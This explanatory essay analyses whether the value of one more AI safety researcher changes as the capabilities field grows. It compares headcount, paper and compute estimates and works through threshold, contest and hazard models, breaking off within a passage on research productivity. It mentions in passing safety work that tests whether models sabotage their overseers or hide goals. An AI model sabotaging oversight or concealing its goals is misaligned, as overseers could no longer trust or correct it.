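# Does the value of an extra AI safety researcher depend on how many people work on capabilities?

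## Who counts as a safety or capabilities researcher, and how many there are

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause severe harm, whether because a system pursues goals nobody intended or because people misuse it. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems better at tasks such as writing code, proving theorems or acting on a user's behalf. The same companies do both, and the capabilities field is far larger. People who worry about severe harm often express the worry as a ratio between the two fields, and some want companies or governments to keep that ratio fixed. Whether the ratio deserves that attention depends on how much good one additional safety researcher does, and whether that amount changes when the capabilities field grows.

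If the number of capabilities researchers doubled and nothing else changed, it is unclear how this should affect a funder deciding whether to pay for one more safety researcher. One could argue that the funder should be more willing, because there would be twice as many capabilities researchers for each safety researcher, or less willing, because dangerous systems would arrive sooner and the new researcher's work may come too late. The doubling might also make no difference, because whether a method for catching a deceptive model works doesn't depend on how many people are building models.

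Let S be the number of safety researchers, C the number of capabilities researchers and P the probability of a good outcome. The marginal value of a safety researcher is the change in P from adding one more. The average value is the field's total contribution to P divided by S. Suppose 1,000 safety researchers have together raised P by 10 percentage points, an average of 0.01 points each. The next researcher might add only 0.002 points because the best problems are taken, or 0.03 because they bring a skill their team lacked. A funder who pays for one more researcher gets the marginal value. The safety-to-capabilities ratio, S divided by C, is a different quantity from both values. If C doubles while S stays the same, the ratio halves, whether or not the marginal value changes.

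Headcounts normally use full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people who each work half-time on safety for a year count as one. Safety and capabilities work can also be compared by money, papers or compute (the processing that computer chips do when developers train and run models), and these measures can give different results. A team training a large model can spend far more on chips per person than a team studying a small one, so safety's share of compute can be lower than its share of people. Paper counts give more weight to researchers who are free to publish.

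### Counting safety researchers

The most detailed public count of the safety field adds up the staff of every organisation its compiler could find that focuses on AI safety or contributes significantly to it. The compiler guessed each organisation's full-time staff from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. The 2022 count was about 300 full-time equivalents in technical research and about 100 in other work, mainly governance, policy and advocacy. An update in September 2025 gave about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, or 1,100 in all. The updated technical list had about 70 organisations, most of them tiny. The largest entries were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) with 40, and METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do, with 31.

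Curves fitted to the 2025 list show technical staff growing by 21 percent a year and non-technical staff by about 30 percent. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals gives higher rates, with technical staff rising from 300 to 600, or 26 percent a year, and non-technical staff from 100 to 500, or 71 percent. Part of the gap arises because the 2025 list added some organisations that already existed in 2022, so comparing the totals overstates growth. The fitted curves understate it because they count each organisation's present staff in every year since its founding, which inflates the early totals. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers from 2010 onwards. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of work in 2015, whereas the compiler had about 50. The true growth rate is probably between 20 and 30 percent a year for technical staff, but is too uncertain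 to estimate for non-technical staff.

The method counts people at organisations known for AI safety, as several readers who work in the field pointed out. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at 18, where the list had 10. The list omitted many Chinese groups, including some that describe themselves as safety institutes. It also leaves out university researchers who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation, and anyone who calls herself a language-model researcher but spends half her week on alignment. In other places the list overcounts. It gave the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 people, of whom a member of its staff thought perhaps a quarter worked on the relevant topics, and one version included the same organisation twice. Still, most of the corrections would raise the total. Another reader noticed that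 each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true present figure is 50 to 100 percent higher than the estimate, which would put the technical field at 900 to 1,200 people rather than 600.

The most important omissions are probably at the large developers. The 2025 technical list has 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, about one in seven of the total. The compiler based these figures on research agendas and publications, counted only teams that work on safety full time, and acknowledged that many other employees might do some safety work. One reader put DeepMind's team at more than 40.

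Nobody seems to have repeated the count in 2026. Extending the fitted growth rates by one year projects nearly 1,400 people by the autumn. AI safety research fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the whole field as counted a year earlier, but these positions are temporary. If we assume, for illustration, that each fellow stays three months, they add 500 to 625 full-time equivalents over the year. How many then find safety jobs is a separate question.

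### Counting capabilities researchers

Capabilities researchers are harder to count than safety researchers. The best available figure is from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which estimated that the United States had about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026. CSET counts jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems, including designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling and deploying them. It built a classifier to identify these jobs in American job postings from January 2010 to February 2026, then estimated the workforce from a dataset of employee profiles. The estimate is lower than earlier counts because it excludes people who only use AI tools in other jobs and people whose tasks AI may change.

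The definition is still very wide for the funder's purposes. An engineer who deploys a fraud-detection model at a bank would seem to qualify, but does little to bring a more capable frontier model closer. A safety engineer who fine-tunes models full-time would also qualify, so some people are counted in both S and C. The figure also covers only one country, while the safety count is global.

A second definition is based on output. The AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI counts "AI authors and inventors", of whom the United States has roughly 220,520, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. This definition excludes the bank's engineer unless she publishes. It also excludes the many people at frontier companies who never put their names on a paper or patent, even though a count of capabilities researchers should include them.

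| Who counts as a capabilities researcher | C | Ratio with 600 technical safety staff | Ratio with all 1,100 safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI development workers (CSET) | 519,000 | 1 to 865 | 1 to 472 |
| US AI authors and inventors (Stanford HAI) | 220,520 | 1 to 368 | 1 to 200 |
| Frontier researchers only (illustration) | 10,000 | 1 to 17 | 1 to 9 |

The last row is invented for illustration because there appears to be no reliable public count of frontier researchers. Company headcounts are a poor substitute. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 some four years later, but that includes salespeople and lawyers. Depending on the definitions, the ratio varies by a factor of more than four without the invented row and nearly a hundred with it. People who quote a single ratio usually don't say which definitions they chose.

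The estimated growth rate may be more reliable than the headcount, because a definition that is too wide by a constant factor doesn't change it. One reader of the safety count suggested that the capabilities field grows by 30 to 40 percent a year, based on company headcounts and the number of machine-learning papers, which doubles every two years or so. This is a rough guess, but if it is right, then at 35 percent C doubles in about 2.3 years, while S, growing at 21 percent, takes 3.6. The ratio of S to C would shrink by about a tenth each year. In the funder's case, the capabilities field doubles while a hiring decision waits, and the same doubling may already be happening over a couple of years.

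### Papers, money and compute

Safety looks like a much larger share of AI research when measured by papers instead of people. An often-repeated estimate is that 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety, compared with the 0.1 to 0.5 percent of people in the first two rows of the table. Both figures could be roughly right. A count by topic includes academics who are missing from the list of organisations, and it may use a broader definition of safety that includes, for example, the robustness of image classifiers. If safety authors published at the same rate as everyone else, 1 to 3 percent of the American authors and inventors alone would be about 2,200 to 6,600 people, or two to six times the 2025 count for the entire world. Many of them would have written one safety paper among several on other topics, which is a reason to count in FTE and also to suspect that the organisational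 count is low.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at what three large developers publish. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index, all collected in January 2026. A language model, Gemini, read each title and assigned probabilities to three topics: safety, capabilities and other. The author rounded the safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve over time for each company. OpenAI's safety share was rising and DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's was clearly falling, which surprised the author, given the company's reputation.

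The author's own caveats considerably weaken the comparison. The exercise gives a blog post on a company's front page the same weight as an entry in a paper index. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a post than Anthropic does. Anthropic's trend could simply reflect more posts about its products, with no change in the proportion of safety work. The author thought DeepMind's index came closest to showing how researchers there spend their time, but safety researchers at the company had told the author that permission to publish was getting harder to obtain. The method also relies on titles, which are weak evidence of what a paper does. Rounding discards mixed work, so a paper to which the model assigns a 45 percent chance of being about safety counts as zero.

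Compute is better defined, at least in principle. Anthropic began publishing figures for it in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company wants outsiders to be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the compute goes. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it chose compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that the company put safety at about 6 percent of its research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026.

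The fullest news account of the 6 percent figure is in Chinese, in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic called the figure conservative. It excludes work that advances both safety and capability, as well as the compute used to run safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The company also warned against treating the share as a measure of total effort, because safety research often does not need compute on the scale of frontier training. The figure comes from one week at one company, which is a small sample, and outside evaluators had not yet checked it.

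The 6 percent is also a share of research compute, which is only part of the compute Anthropic buys. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers took at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, for the research group Epoch AI) puts that spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If everything that paying customers did not use went to research, and if the July week was typical, safety research took about 4 percent of the total, or about $400 million in the quarter. That would be $10 million of compute for each of the 40 technical safety staff whom the 2025 list gives Anthropic. This is hard to believe even allowing for a year of hiring, so the list probably misses a good part of the company's safety staff. Headcounts are also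 becoming a weaker guide to effort, since by August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work.

Compute spending also seems to be growing faster than the workforce. By You's figures, Anthropic's compute spending quadruples each year, so it doubles every six months, while the capabilities workforce may need more than two years to double. If safety kept a constant 6 percent of research compute, its compute would quadruple too, and the ratio of safety to capabilities would stay flat in compute while it kept falling in people. A funder who hears that the capabilities field has doubled would therefore benefit from checking whether this refers to compute or people.

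### Work that fits both labels

All of these measures assume that people can tell safety research from capabilities research. Often they can. A team that writes faster training code is doing capabilities research, and a team that tests whether a model will sabotage its overseers is doing safety research. But a lot of work could count as either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which makes the model both better behaved and more useful. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model's network, can expose a hidden goal or show engineers how to build a better model. METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, two of the largest entries on the safety list, are included because of their evaluations, but a developer can use a hard test of dangerous skills as a training target.

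Who counts as a safety researcher depends partly on which harm someone has in mind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) is a welfare analysis that concludes the world invests too little in safety. Growiec and Prettner use "alignment" only to mean making the goals of very advanced AI compatible with the long-run flourishing of humankind. They exclude training today's chatbots to give fewer unwanted answers, which they do not expect to work on more powerful systems. By that standard, much of what companies call alignment would not count toward S, though a researcher worried mainly about misuse in the next two years would still include it.

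The problem matters more when money or permission depends on the label. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition that could support a legal or voluntary limit on the compute that companies spend on improving their models. Companies must not be able to get around such a definition by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts must agree on how it applies. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition to meet both conditions would class everything an AI company does as capabilities. They choose a narrower one so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety, but they accept that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification and prefer to err by calling too much work capabilities. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which is sensible for a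 compute limit but useless for a headcount, where a theorist who needs little compute counts as much as anyone. Gan makes the related point that enforcement is harder when it depends on telling safety research from capabilities research than when it depends on whether a job is training a model or serving customers, which cloud providers can see.

The conventions differ in how they classify work that serves both safety and capabilities. According to IT之家, Anthropic leaves such work out of the safety share, and Westover and Sheffield would put doubtful cases under capabilities. The organisational count goes by employer, so an interpretability researcher at a safety non-profit counts as one full safety researcher, while someone doing identical work on a product team may not count at all. These choices can change the ratio a lot. Imagine a company with 50 people on pure safety work, 150 on dual-purpose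 work and 800 on pure capabilities work. Putting the 150 under capabilities gives a safety-to-capabilities ratio of 50 to 950, or about 5 percent. Putting them under safety gives 200 to 800, or 25 percent. Reclassifying them doesn't change the work anyone does, so it doesn't change the value of an extra safety researcher.

Splitting the 150 evenly, as FTE accounting would suggest, gives 125 to 875, or 14 percent. That method suits people who do safety in the morning and product work in the afternoon, but the overlap here comes from work that serves both fields at once, such as a single experiment that makes a model both safer and more capable. For a valuation, it is cleaner to count each person once, by the main purpose of the work, and to treat any effect on the other field as a spillover, measured separately. The interpretability researcher whose tool ends up speeding up training then counts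 as one safety researcher, and the harm from faster training is subtracted from what she adds to P.

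## Choosing how the outcome depends on the two fields

To estimate the value of one more safety researcher, the funder needs both headcounts and a formula that links S and C to P, the probability of a good outcome. People who argue about the safety-to-capabilities ratio usually have such a formula in mind but seldom write it down, even though the choice greatly affects the answer. With one plausible formula, doubling C halves the value of the next safety researcher. With another, doubling C doesn't change that value. With two more, it can raise or lower the value, depending on how well safety was doing beforehand.

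### Racing towards a required ratio

The simplest model in which the ratio of safety work to capabilities work decides the outcome is a threshold model that people in AI safety have argued over. Every researcher contributes some safety work and some capabilities work. The outcome is good if total safety work, S, exceeds C/n, and bad otherwise, where C is total capabilities work and n is the number of capabilities researchers one safety researcher can offset. If n were 50, a world with 10,000 capabilities researchers would need more than 200 safety researchers for a good outcome. Nobody knows n, so the probability of a good outcome, P, is the probability that S/C exceeds 1/n.

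The model was a response to safety researchers who worried that their own work might speed up dangerous AI. Someone who contributes to both fields raises S/C, and therefore P, as long as their ratio of safety to capabilities work is higher than the rest of the world's. Suppose safety makes up 3 percent of AI research, with 3 units of safety work and 97 of capabilities work, a ratio of 0.031. A new project adds half a unit of each. The totals become 3.5 and 97.5, and the ratio rises to 0.036, even though half of the project's work was on capabilities. If this is right, the typical safety researcher should worry a bit less about helping capabilities and a bit more about doing enough safety work. An earlier paper by Gooen and Shovelain, *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, set a similar limit on how much general AI knowledge a project can produce per unit of safety knowledge before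 it does net harm.

By the same arithmetic, adding one safety researcher does as much good as removing C/S capabilities researchers, because one more safety researcher raises the ratio by a fraction 1/S and one fewer capabilities researcher raises it by about 1/C. With 600 technical safety staff and the illustrative 10,000 frontier researchers, C/S is about 17. One commenter guessed that a programme training safety researchers would break even if it sent 100 people into capabilities for each one it sent into safety, though the commenter didn't think 10 was unreasonable either. The ratio is useful for judging work that adds people to both fields, but it doesn't determine how much good either kind of researcher does.

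One of several objections to the model was that if the average contributor does a lot of harm, someone who does slightly less harm is still doing harm. This can't happen in the threshold model, because doubling both fields leaves S/C unchanged and so leaves P unchanged. But it can happen if doubling both fields increases the danger. In that case, a contributor's ratio of safety to capabilities work has to exceed the world's by some margin before the contributor helps.

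Another reply was that a project's share of safety work should be compared with the share in all the work the world will have done by the time the outcome is clear. The comparison matters mainly in scenarios where a little extra effort could change the outcome. If companies and governments move heavily into safety later in those scenarios, the project has to exceed a higher share than today's. A project that does 10 percent safety work easily exceeds the world's share if that is 3 percent, but not if it ends up at 20 percent.

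A more basic objection is that the race may not be symmetric. Even with 10,000 safety researchers and 100 capabilities researchers, the 100 might build something lethal before the 10,000 have a plan that prevents it. The model can allow for this by assigning some probability to required ratios above 100. But if safety research mainly produces warnings that some system isn't safe, developers can ignore them, and if they do, a higher S doesn't change P. That doesn't fit the model, which assumes that P depends on S.

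The model also assumes that research adds up in interchangeable units, which is doubtful when one missing idea can make the rest useless. Someone who thinks only an unforeseen breakthrough could lead to a good outcome has no reason to consider the ratio, and should want to delay all research, whatever its mix, to leave more time for the breakthrough.

### Linear, logarithmic and fixed requirements

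The threshold model gives a value for P only if we specify how likely each required ratio is. If our beliefs are log-uniform, meaning that every doubling of the requirement within some range is equally likely, then P rises linearly with the logarithm of S/C. The model's original version assumed log-uniform beliefs but mistakenly concluded that P rises linearly with S/C itself. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* derives the general formula for a problem whose difficulty could lie anywhere between x and y. The chance of success from effort z is ln(z/x) divided by ln(y/x), so each doubling of effort raises the chance of success by the same amount.

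Suppose the required ratio could lie anywhere from 1 to 1,000 up to 1 to 1, a range of three factors of ten. A world with one safety researcher per 100 capabilities researchers is one factor of ten above the bottom of that range, so P is 33 percent. Doubling the ratio to 1 to 50 adds 10 percentage points, and doubling it again adds another 10. For P to be linear in S/C over the same range, beliefs would have to be uniform over the ratio itself, so that a required ratio above one half is as likely as one below it. P at 1 to 100 would then be about 1 percent. Few people who say they have no idea what ratio is necessary would endorse those beliefs.

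The answer for the funder differs between the two cases. If P is linear in S/C, then P = mS/C, where m is a constant. The marginal value of a safety researcher is the rate at which P changes with S, which is m/C, so doubling C halves it. This value doesn't depend on S, so until P reaches its ceiling, the ten-thousandth safety researcher adds the same amount as the first, which is hard to believe of any research field.

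If P is linear in ln(S/C), then P = constant + ln(S/C)/w, where w is the width of the plausible range in natural logarithms. Since ln(S/C) is ln S minus ln C, P rises with S at a rate of 1/(wS), which doesn't depend on C. In the illustration, w is ln 1,000, or about 6.9, so with 1,000 safety researchers, the next one adds about 0.014 percentage points to P. This increase is the same whether there are 10,000 capabilities researchers, when P is 67 percent, or 100,000, when P is 33 percent.

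This result holds only if the actual ratio is inside the plausible range. Below the range P is zero and above it P is already one, so an extra researcher adds nothing in either case. Log-uniform beliefs are also a rough approximation. The Global Priorities Project recommends them for problems of unknown difficulty because they are easy to work with and, across the middle of the range, seldom wrong by much more than a factor of two.

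A third possibility is that safety needs a fixed amount of work by a fixed date. For example, a government might have set the date on which an automated system takes over its power grid, and engineers might need a fixed but unknown amount of research to make that system trustworthy. P then depends on S and the time left but not on C, because hiring more capabilities researchers neither adds to the engineers' work nor changes the date.

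Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, uses a version of this for AI. He expects the chance of success to rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources devoted to the problem, so each extra unit of work adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is all the relevant work done before the world needs the solution. In this model, capabilities researchers can affect x only by changing when the solution is needed. He compared AI arriving within twenty years with AI arriving in the fifty years after that, using median guesses from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute: the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, the late case would attract ten times the total work, and present work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early case. Multiplying these three numbers gives about three, so extra work aimed at the early case is about three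 times as valuable as extra work aimed at the late one, mainly because so few people would have worked on the problem by then.

An earlier date therefore raises the value of a year of safety work, provided the work can still be finished in time to count, but it does less to raise the value of a permanent hire. If S researchers work for T years, total work is ST, and one more year of work adds 1/(wST) to P, so halving T doubles the value of that year. A researcher who stays until the deadline works for all T years and so adds 1/(wS), regardless of T.

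### A contest between the fields

The linear and logarithmic forms have sharp edges, because P runs straight up to zero or one and then stops. A smoother alternative is the contest form that economists use for lobbying and war, where each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort:

P = S/(S + kC)

The constant k is the weight of one capabilities researcher relative to one safety researcher. P approaches one when S is much larger than kC, and zero when S is much smaller. The odds of success, P/(1 − P), are S/(kC), so doubling C halves the odds.

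The marginal value, the rate at which P changes with S, is kC/(S + kC)². Since P is S/(S + kC) and 1 − P is kC/(S + kC), this equals P(1 − P)/S. For a given S, it is highest when P is one half and falls towards zero as P approaches 0 or 1.

Doubling C halves the odds of success. This raises the value of the next safety researcher if P starts above about 0.59 and lowers it if P starts below that. If P starts at 0.9, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1 and P falls to 0.82. P(1 − P) rises from 0.090 to 0.149, so the next safety researcher is worth 65 percent more. If P starts at 0.5, it falls to 0.33 and the value falls by 11 percent. If P starts at 0.1, it falls to 0.05 and the value falls by 45 percent.

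### Adding up a hazard

Economists who study existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster, usually work with a hazard instead. A hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, X, and the probability of surviving the period is e^(−X). That probability is about 90 percent if X is 0.1, 37 percent if X is 1, and 10 percent if X is 2.3.

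*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019) presents the best-known model of this kind. Its economy has a consumption sector and a safety sector, and each employs scientists who produce ideas and workers who use them. The hazard is proportional to C^a/H^b, where a and b are positive constants (the paper uses Greek letters that have other meanings here). C and H are total consumption and total safety output, not numbers of researchers. Safety output covers anything that lowers the risk of catastrophe, from arms treaties to laboratory protection.

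He finds that the outcome depends heavily on a − b, which he calls the scale effect. Suppose society always gives the same fraction of its workers and scientists to safety, so that consumption and safety output grow at the same rate. If b is larger than a, the hazard shrinks towards zero and humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely. If a is larger, the hazard grows without limit. For example, if a exceeds b by 0.1 and both outputs grow at 3 percent a year, the hazard grows by about 0.3 percent a year. A fixed share for safety keeps the hazard constant only if a and b are equal, and even a constant hazard eventually ends in catastrophe.

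When society can change the share, the hazard may rise and then fall. Richer people gain less from further consumption and have more to lose by dying, so they choose to spend more on safety. In that case, faster growth raises risk at first but improves the odds of long-run survival, because people become rich enough to pay for safety sooner.

To use the equation for the funder's question, replace the two outputs with headcounts and look at one period, such as the years until very advanced AI is in wide use. This is a simplification that Aschenbrenner doesn't make. The cumulative hazard is then X = zC^a/S^b, where z is a constant, and P is e^(−X). One more safety researcher lowers X by bX/S, and each small reduction in X raises P by e^(−X) times as much. The marginal value is therefore

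bXe^(−X)/S

For a given S, the next safety researcher is most valuable when X is 1 and P is 37 percent. Increasing C raises X, which makes her more valuable while X is below 1 and less valuable once X is above 1.

When a is 1, doubling C doubles X and multiplies the marginal value by 2e^(−X), which is twice the original P. The marginal value therefore rises by 80 percent if P starts at 0.9, stays the same if P starts at 0.5, and falls by 80 percent if P starts at 0.1. These changes are smaller when a is smaller. With a at 0.5, doubling C raises the marginal value by 35 percent if P starts at 0.9 and lowers it by 45 percent if P starts at 0.1.

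| Link between S, C and P | Marginal value | Doubling C, from P = 0.9 | From P = 0.5 | From P = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in S/C | m/C | −50% | −50% | −50% |
| Linear in ln(S/C), inside the plausible range | 1/(wS) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed requirement by a fixed date | does not involve C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Contest | P(1 − P)/S | +65% | −11% | −45% |
| Hazard, with a = 1 | bXe^(−X)/S | +80% | 0 | −80% |

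The starting values of P and the percentages calculated from them are illustrative. The contest and hazard forms come from different fields and have different formulas, but in both, more capabilities work raises the value of an extra safety researcher when safety is likely to succeed and lowers it when safety is likely to fail.

This is because one extra person matters only when the outcome is close enough for one person to change it. Such close calls are rare both when safety is far ahead and when it is far behind. A bigger capabilities field makes them more common in the first case and rarer in the second. Log-uniform beliefs are the special case in which close calls are equally common at every ratio in the range, so C drops out. In the linear case, close calls are most common near the top of the range, so more capabilities work always makes them rarer.

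If C doubles, a funder who thinks safety has a 90 percent chance of success should therefore become keener to hire, while one who puts it at 10 percent should become less keen. This is a problem for the usual argument about the ratio, in which people who are pessimistic about safety cite a growing capabilities field as the reason to hire. They may still be right to hire, but in the contest and hazard forms, their reason has to be that safety researchers are worth their cost even though the growth in capabilities has made each of them less valuable.

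The hazard form also changes the test for people who contribute to both fields. A small contribution lowers X if b times its percentage addition to S is larger than a times its percentage addition to C, so the contributor's ratio of safety to capabilities work has to exceed a/b times the world's ratio. In an invented example, the world has 1,000 safety researchers and 10,000 capabilities researchers, and a training programme adds 500 to each field. This raises S by 50 percent and C by 5 percent. Calculated exactly, the programme reduces the hazard unless a is more than about eight times b, so the objection about scale has to be very strong to change this conclusion. The objection matters more for a project whose mix is only slightly better than the world's.

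### What the hazard equation leaves out

Nobody has good evidence for the values of a and b. Measuring them would require historical data on safety output and on the chance of man-made extinction, and the second is nearly impossible to get. According to one detailed critique of Aschenbrenner's equation, the exponents probably aren't constants. Today's safety methods may be weak compared with the danger, and later ones much stronger, perhaps with the help of mature AI. Someone who measured a and b now would then conclude that catastrophe was inevitable when it wasn't. Society could also switch from dangerous products to safer ones without consuming less, which amounts to choosing a lower a. The critique's conclusion is that the model should shift people's views only a little, since other equally reasonable equations give different results.

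A second problem is that the hazard in Aschenbrenner's model depends on how much the world produces, not on how fast things are changing. In a discussion headed *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. In the model, the hazard would stay at its current level and the risk would keep adding up. The commenter expected the hazard to drop towards zero at first, presumably because nobody would be trying anything new. A defender of the model conceded that some risk comes from experiments that might go wrong, but thought that most of the present hazard came from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, which would remain dangerous if research stopped.

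Others doubted the assumption that society chooses its safety spending as a single well-informed planner would, because such a planner would never have built nuclear weapons. Companies and states that fear falling behind a rival take risks they wouldn't take if they decided together, and greater wealth doesn't necessarily prevent that.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model in a new version of *Existential Risk and Growth*. The hazard now depends on the level of technology and a policy choice, and no longer on safety output. The policy choice is the fraction of possible consumption that society keeps instead of giving up for safety. Better technology raises the hazard if policy stays the same, and a stricter policy lowers it. They also distinguish two kinds of risk. State risk comes from having a dangerous technology and accumulates for as long as the world stays at that level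 of technology. Transition risk comes from developing the technology.

With state risk alone, speeding up all technology together can't increase total risk, because the world passes through the same dangerous levels and spends less time at each. In the paper's illustrative simulation, a sudden ten-year leap forward adds 0.7 percentage points to a survival probability of about 65 percent. With transition risk, the effect depends on how the hazard responds to speed. If running two experiments at once is as risky as running them one after the other, speed makes no difference to total risk, as in the economist Charles Jones's models of risky technology. If running them together is riskier, faster development raises total risk unless policy responds.

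Trammell and Aschenbrenner (December 2025 version) emphasise the rate of growth that minimises risk. They argue that this rate is typically positive and may well be high, because a world that already has some risky technology isn't safe if it stops growing. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, takes this to mean that slowing technology down usually makes catastrophe more likely.

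That reading goes too far for AI capabilities. The result about state risk holds when every technology that affects the hazard speeds up together, but hiring capabilities researchers speeds up only one side. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give a counterexample in which protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology advances. If the technology advances slowly enough, the cumulative hazard stays finite and humanity may survive, but past a certain speed the cumulative hazard becomes infinite and survival is impossible. Increasing C while S stays the same is much closer to this case than to all the technologies speeding up together.

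The revision also makes the model less useful for valuing a safety researcher, because it has no separate quantity of safety research to increase. Two models from late 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) and the model by Gan, restore that quantity. In both, safety research builds a stock of knowledge, K, and the hazard at every later moment is multiplied by e^(−K), so state risk and the risk from advancing shrink by the same proportion. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts later hazards to about 36 percent of what they would have been. Quadrupling safety's share of resources makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. During a pause in development, the risk from advancing stops, while the state risk continues but falls as knowledge grows. This partly answers the commenter's objection about halted growth.

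In these models, the peak is still at X = 1. If an extra researcher adds a small amount to K at the start of the period, P rises by that amount times Xe^(−X). Only the factor in front of Xe^(−X) differs from the earlier formula, and the two formulas are identical if K grows with the logarithm of S (K = b ln S). Whether research gives logarithmic returns therefore affects how fast the value of an extra researcher falls as S grows, but has little effect on how it varies with C.

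The newer models don't assume that a bigger capabilities field must raise X. In Gan's model, a faster field spends fewer months at each level of capability, which reduces state risk. It also leaves safety researchers less time to learn before the next level, which makes each later step more dangerous. Gan assigns half of the cumulative hazard to state risk in the baseline, so neither effect is negligible. Which is larger depends on how the hazard changes with capability and on how productive safety research is. If the reduction in state risk is larger, doubling C lowers X and the pattern in the table reverses, so that a safety researcher becomes less valuable where safety was likely to succeed and more valuable where it was likely to fail.

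Competition can also change the sign. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human-level abilities, and divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. Whether it raises or lowers the conditional risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value. Above that value, firms race even though each expects to lose from success. The same extra capabilities researchers could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a crowded market and less likely in a small one, or the reverse, and a funder who knows only S and C can't tell which.

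## Estimating how fast returns to research fall

The formulas for P so far use the number of researchers, but researchers change the outcome only through what they find out. Doubling a field's staff might double its knowledge, increase it by a fifth or multiply it by ten. If capabilities research gains more from a doubling than safety research does, safety falls behind when both fields double, even though the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers stays the same.

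### The idea production function

An idea production function gives the rate of research progress from the effort put in and the knowledge already found. The usual version goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, who wrote it for whole economies:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

A is the level of knowledge, measured by something that knowledge improves, such as how much an economy produces from given labour and machines, or how little computing a program needs for a given job. dA/dt is how fast A rises, so the left side is a growth rate, such as 5 percent a year. I is research effort, usually measured in researchers or spending, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

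The duplication exponent, λ, measures how the current growth rate responds to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly repeat one another's work or crowd one another. The depletion exponent, β, measures how much harder further progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 1, the growth rate halves whenever knowledge doubles, unless effort rises.

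Suppose effort grows at a steady rate g_I for long enough that knowledge also grows at a steady rate, g_A. The left side of the formula is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. On the right, A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A and I^λ grows at the rate λg_I, and these cancel only if βg_A = λg_I. Therefore

g_A/g_I = λ/β = r

Knowledge (A) grows by r percent for every 1 percent that effort (I) grows, so A is proportional to I^r, where r is the returns to research effort. Doubling effort eventually multiplies knowledge by 2^r, which is 1.2 if r is 0.25, 2 if r is 1, and 2.6 if r is 1.4.

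When hiring changes, the growth rate of knowledge can take many years to approach its new steady value. The formula implies that the gap shrinks at a rate of roughly λg_I a year. If λ is 0.5, for illustration, a safety field whose headcount grows by 21 percent a year would need about seven years to get halfway, and one that more than doubles every year would need less than two. A funder who expects very advanced AI within five years can't rely on r alone, because over a few years the effect of an extra researcher depends more on λ.

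### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known evidence that β is above zero comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, in which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared growth with the number of researchers behind it in a range of industries, products and firms. They found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity, the growth obtained per researcher, was falling sharply. Their standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips. Maintaining that pace required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing less than an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. For the US economy as a whole, they estimated that research productivity halves every 13 years (quoted in Shkliarevsky, 2022, *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?*). The country would therefore have to double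 its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at the same rate.

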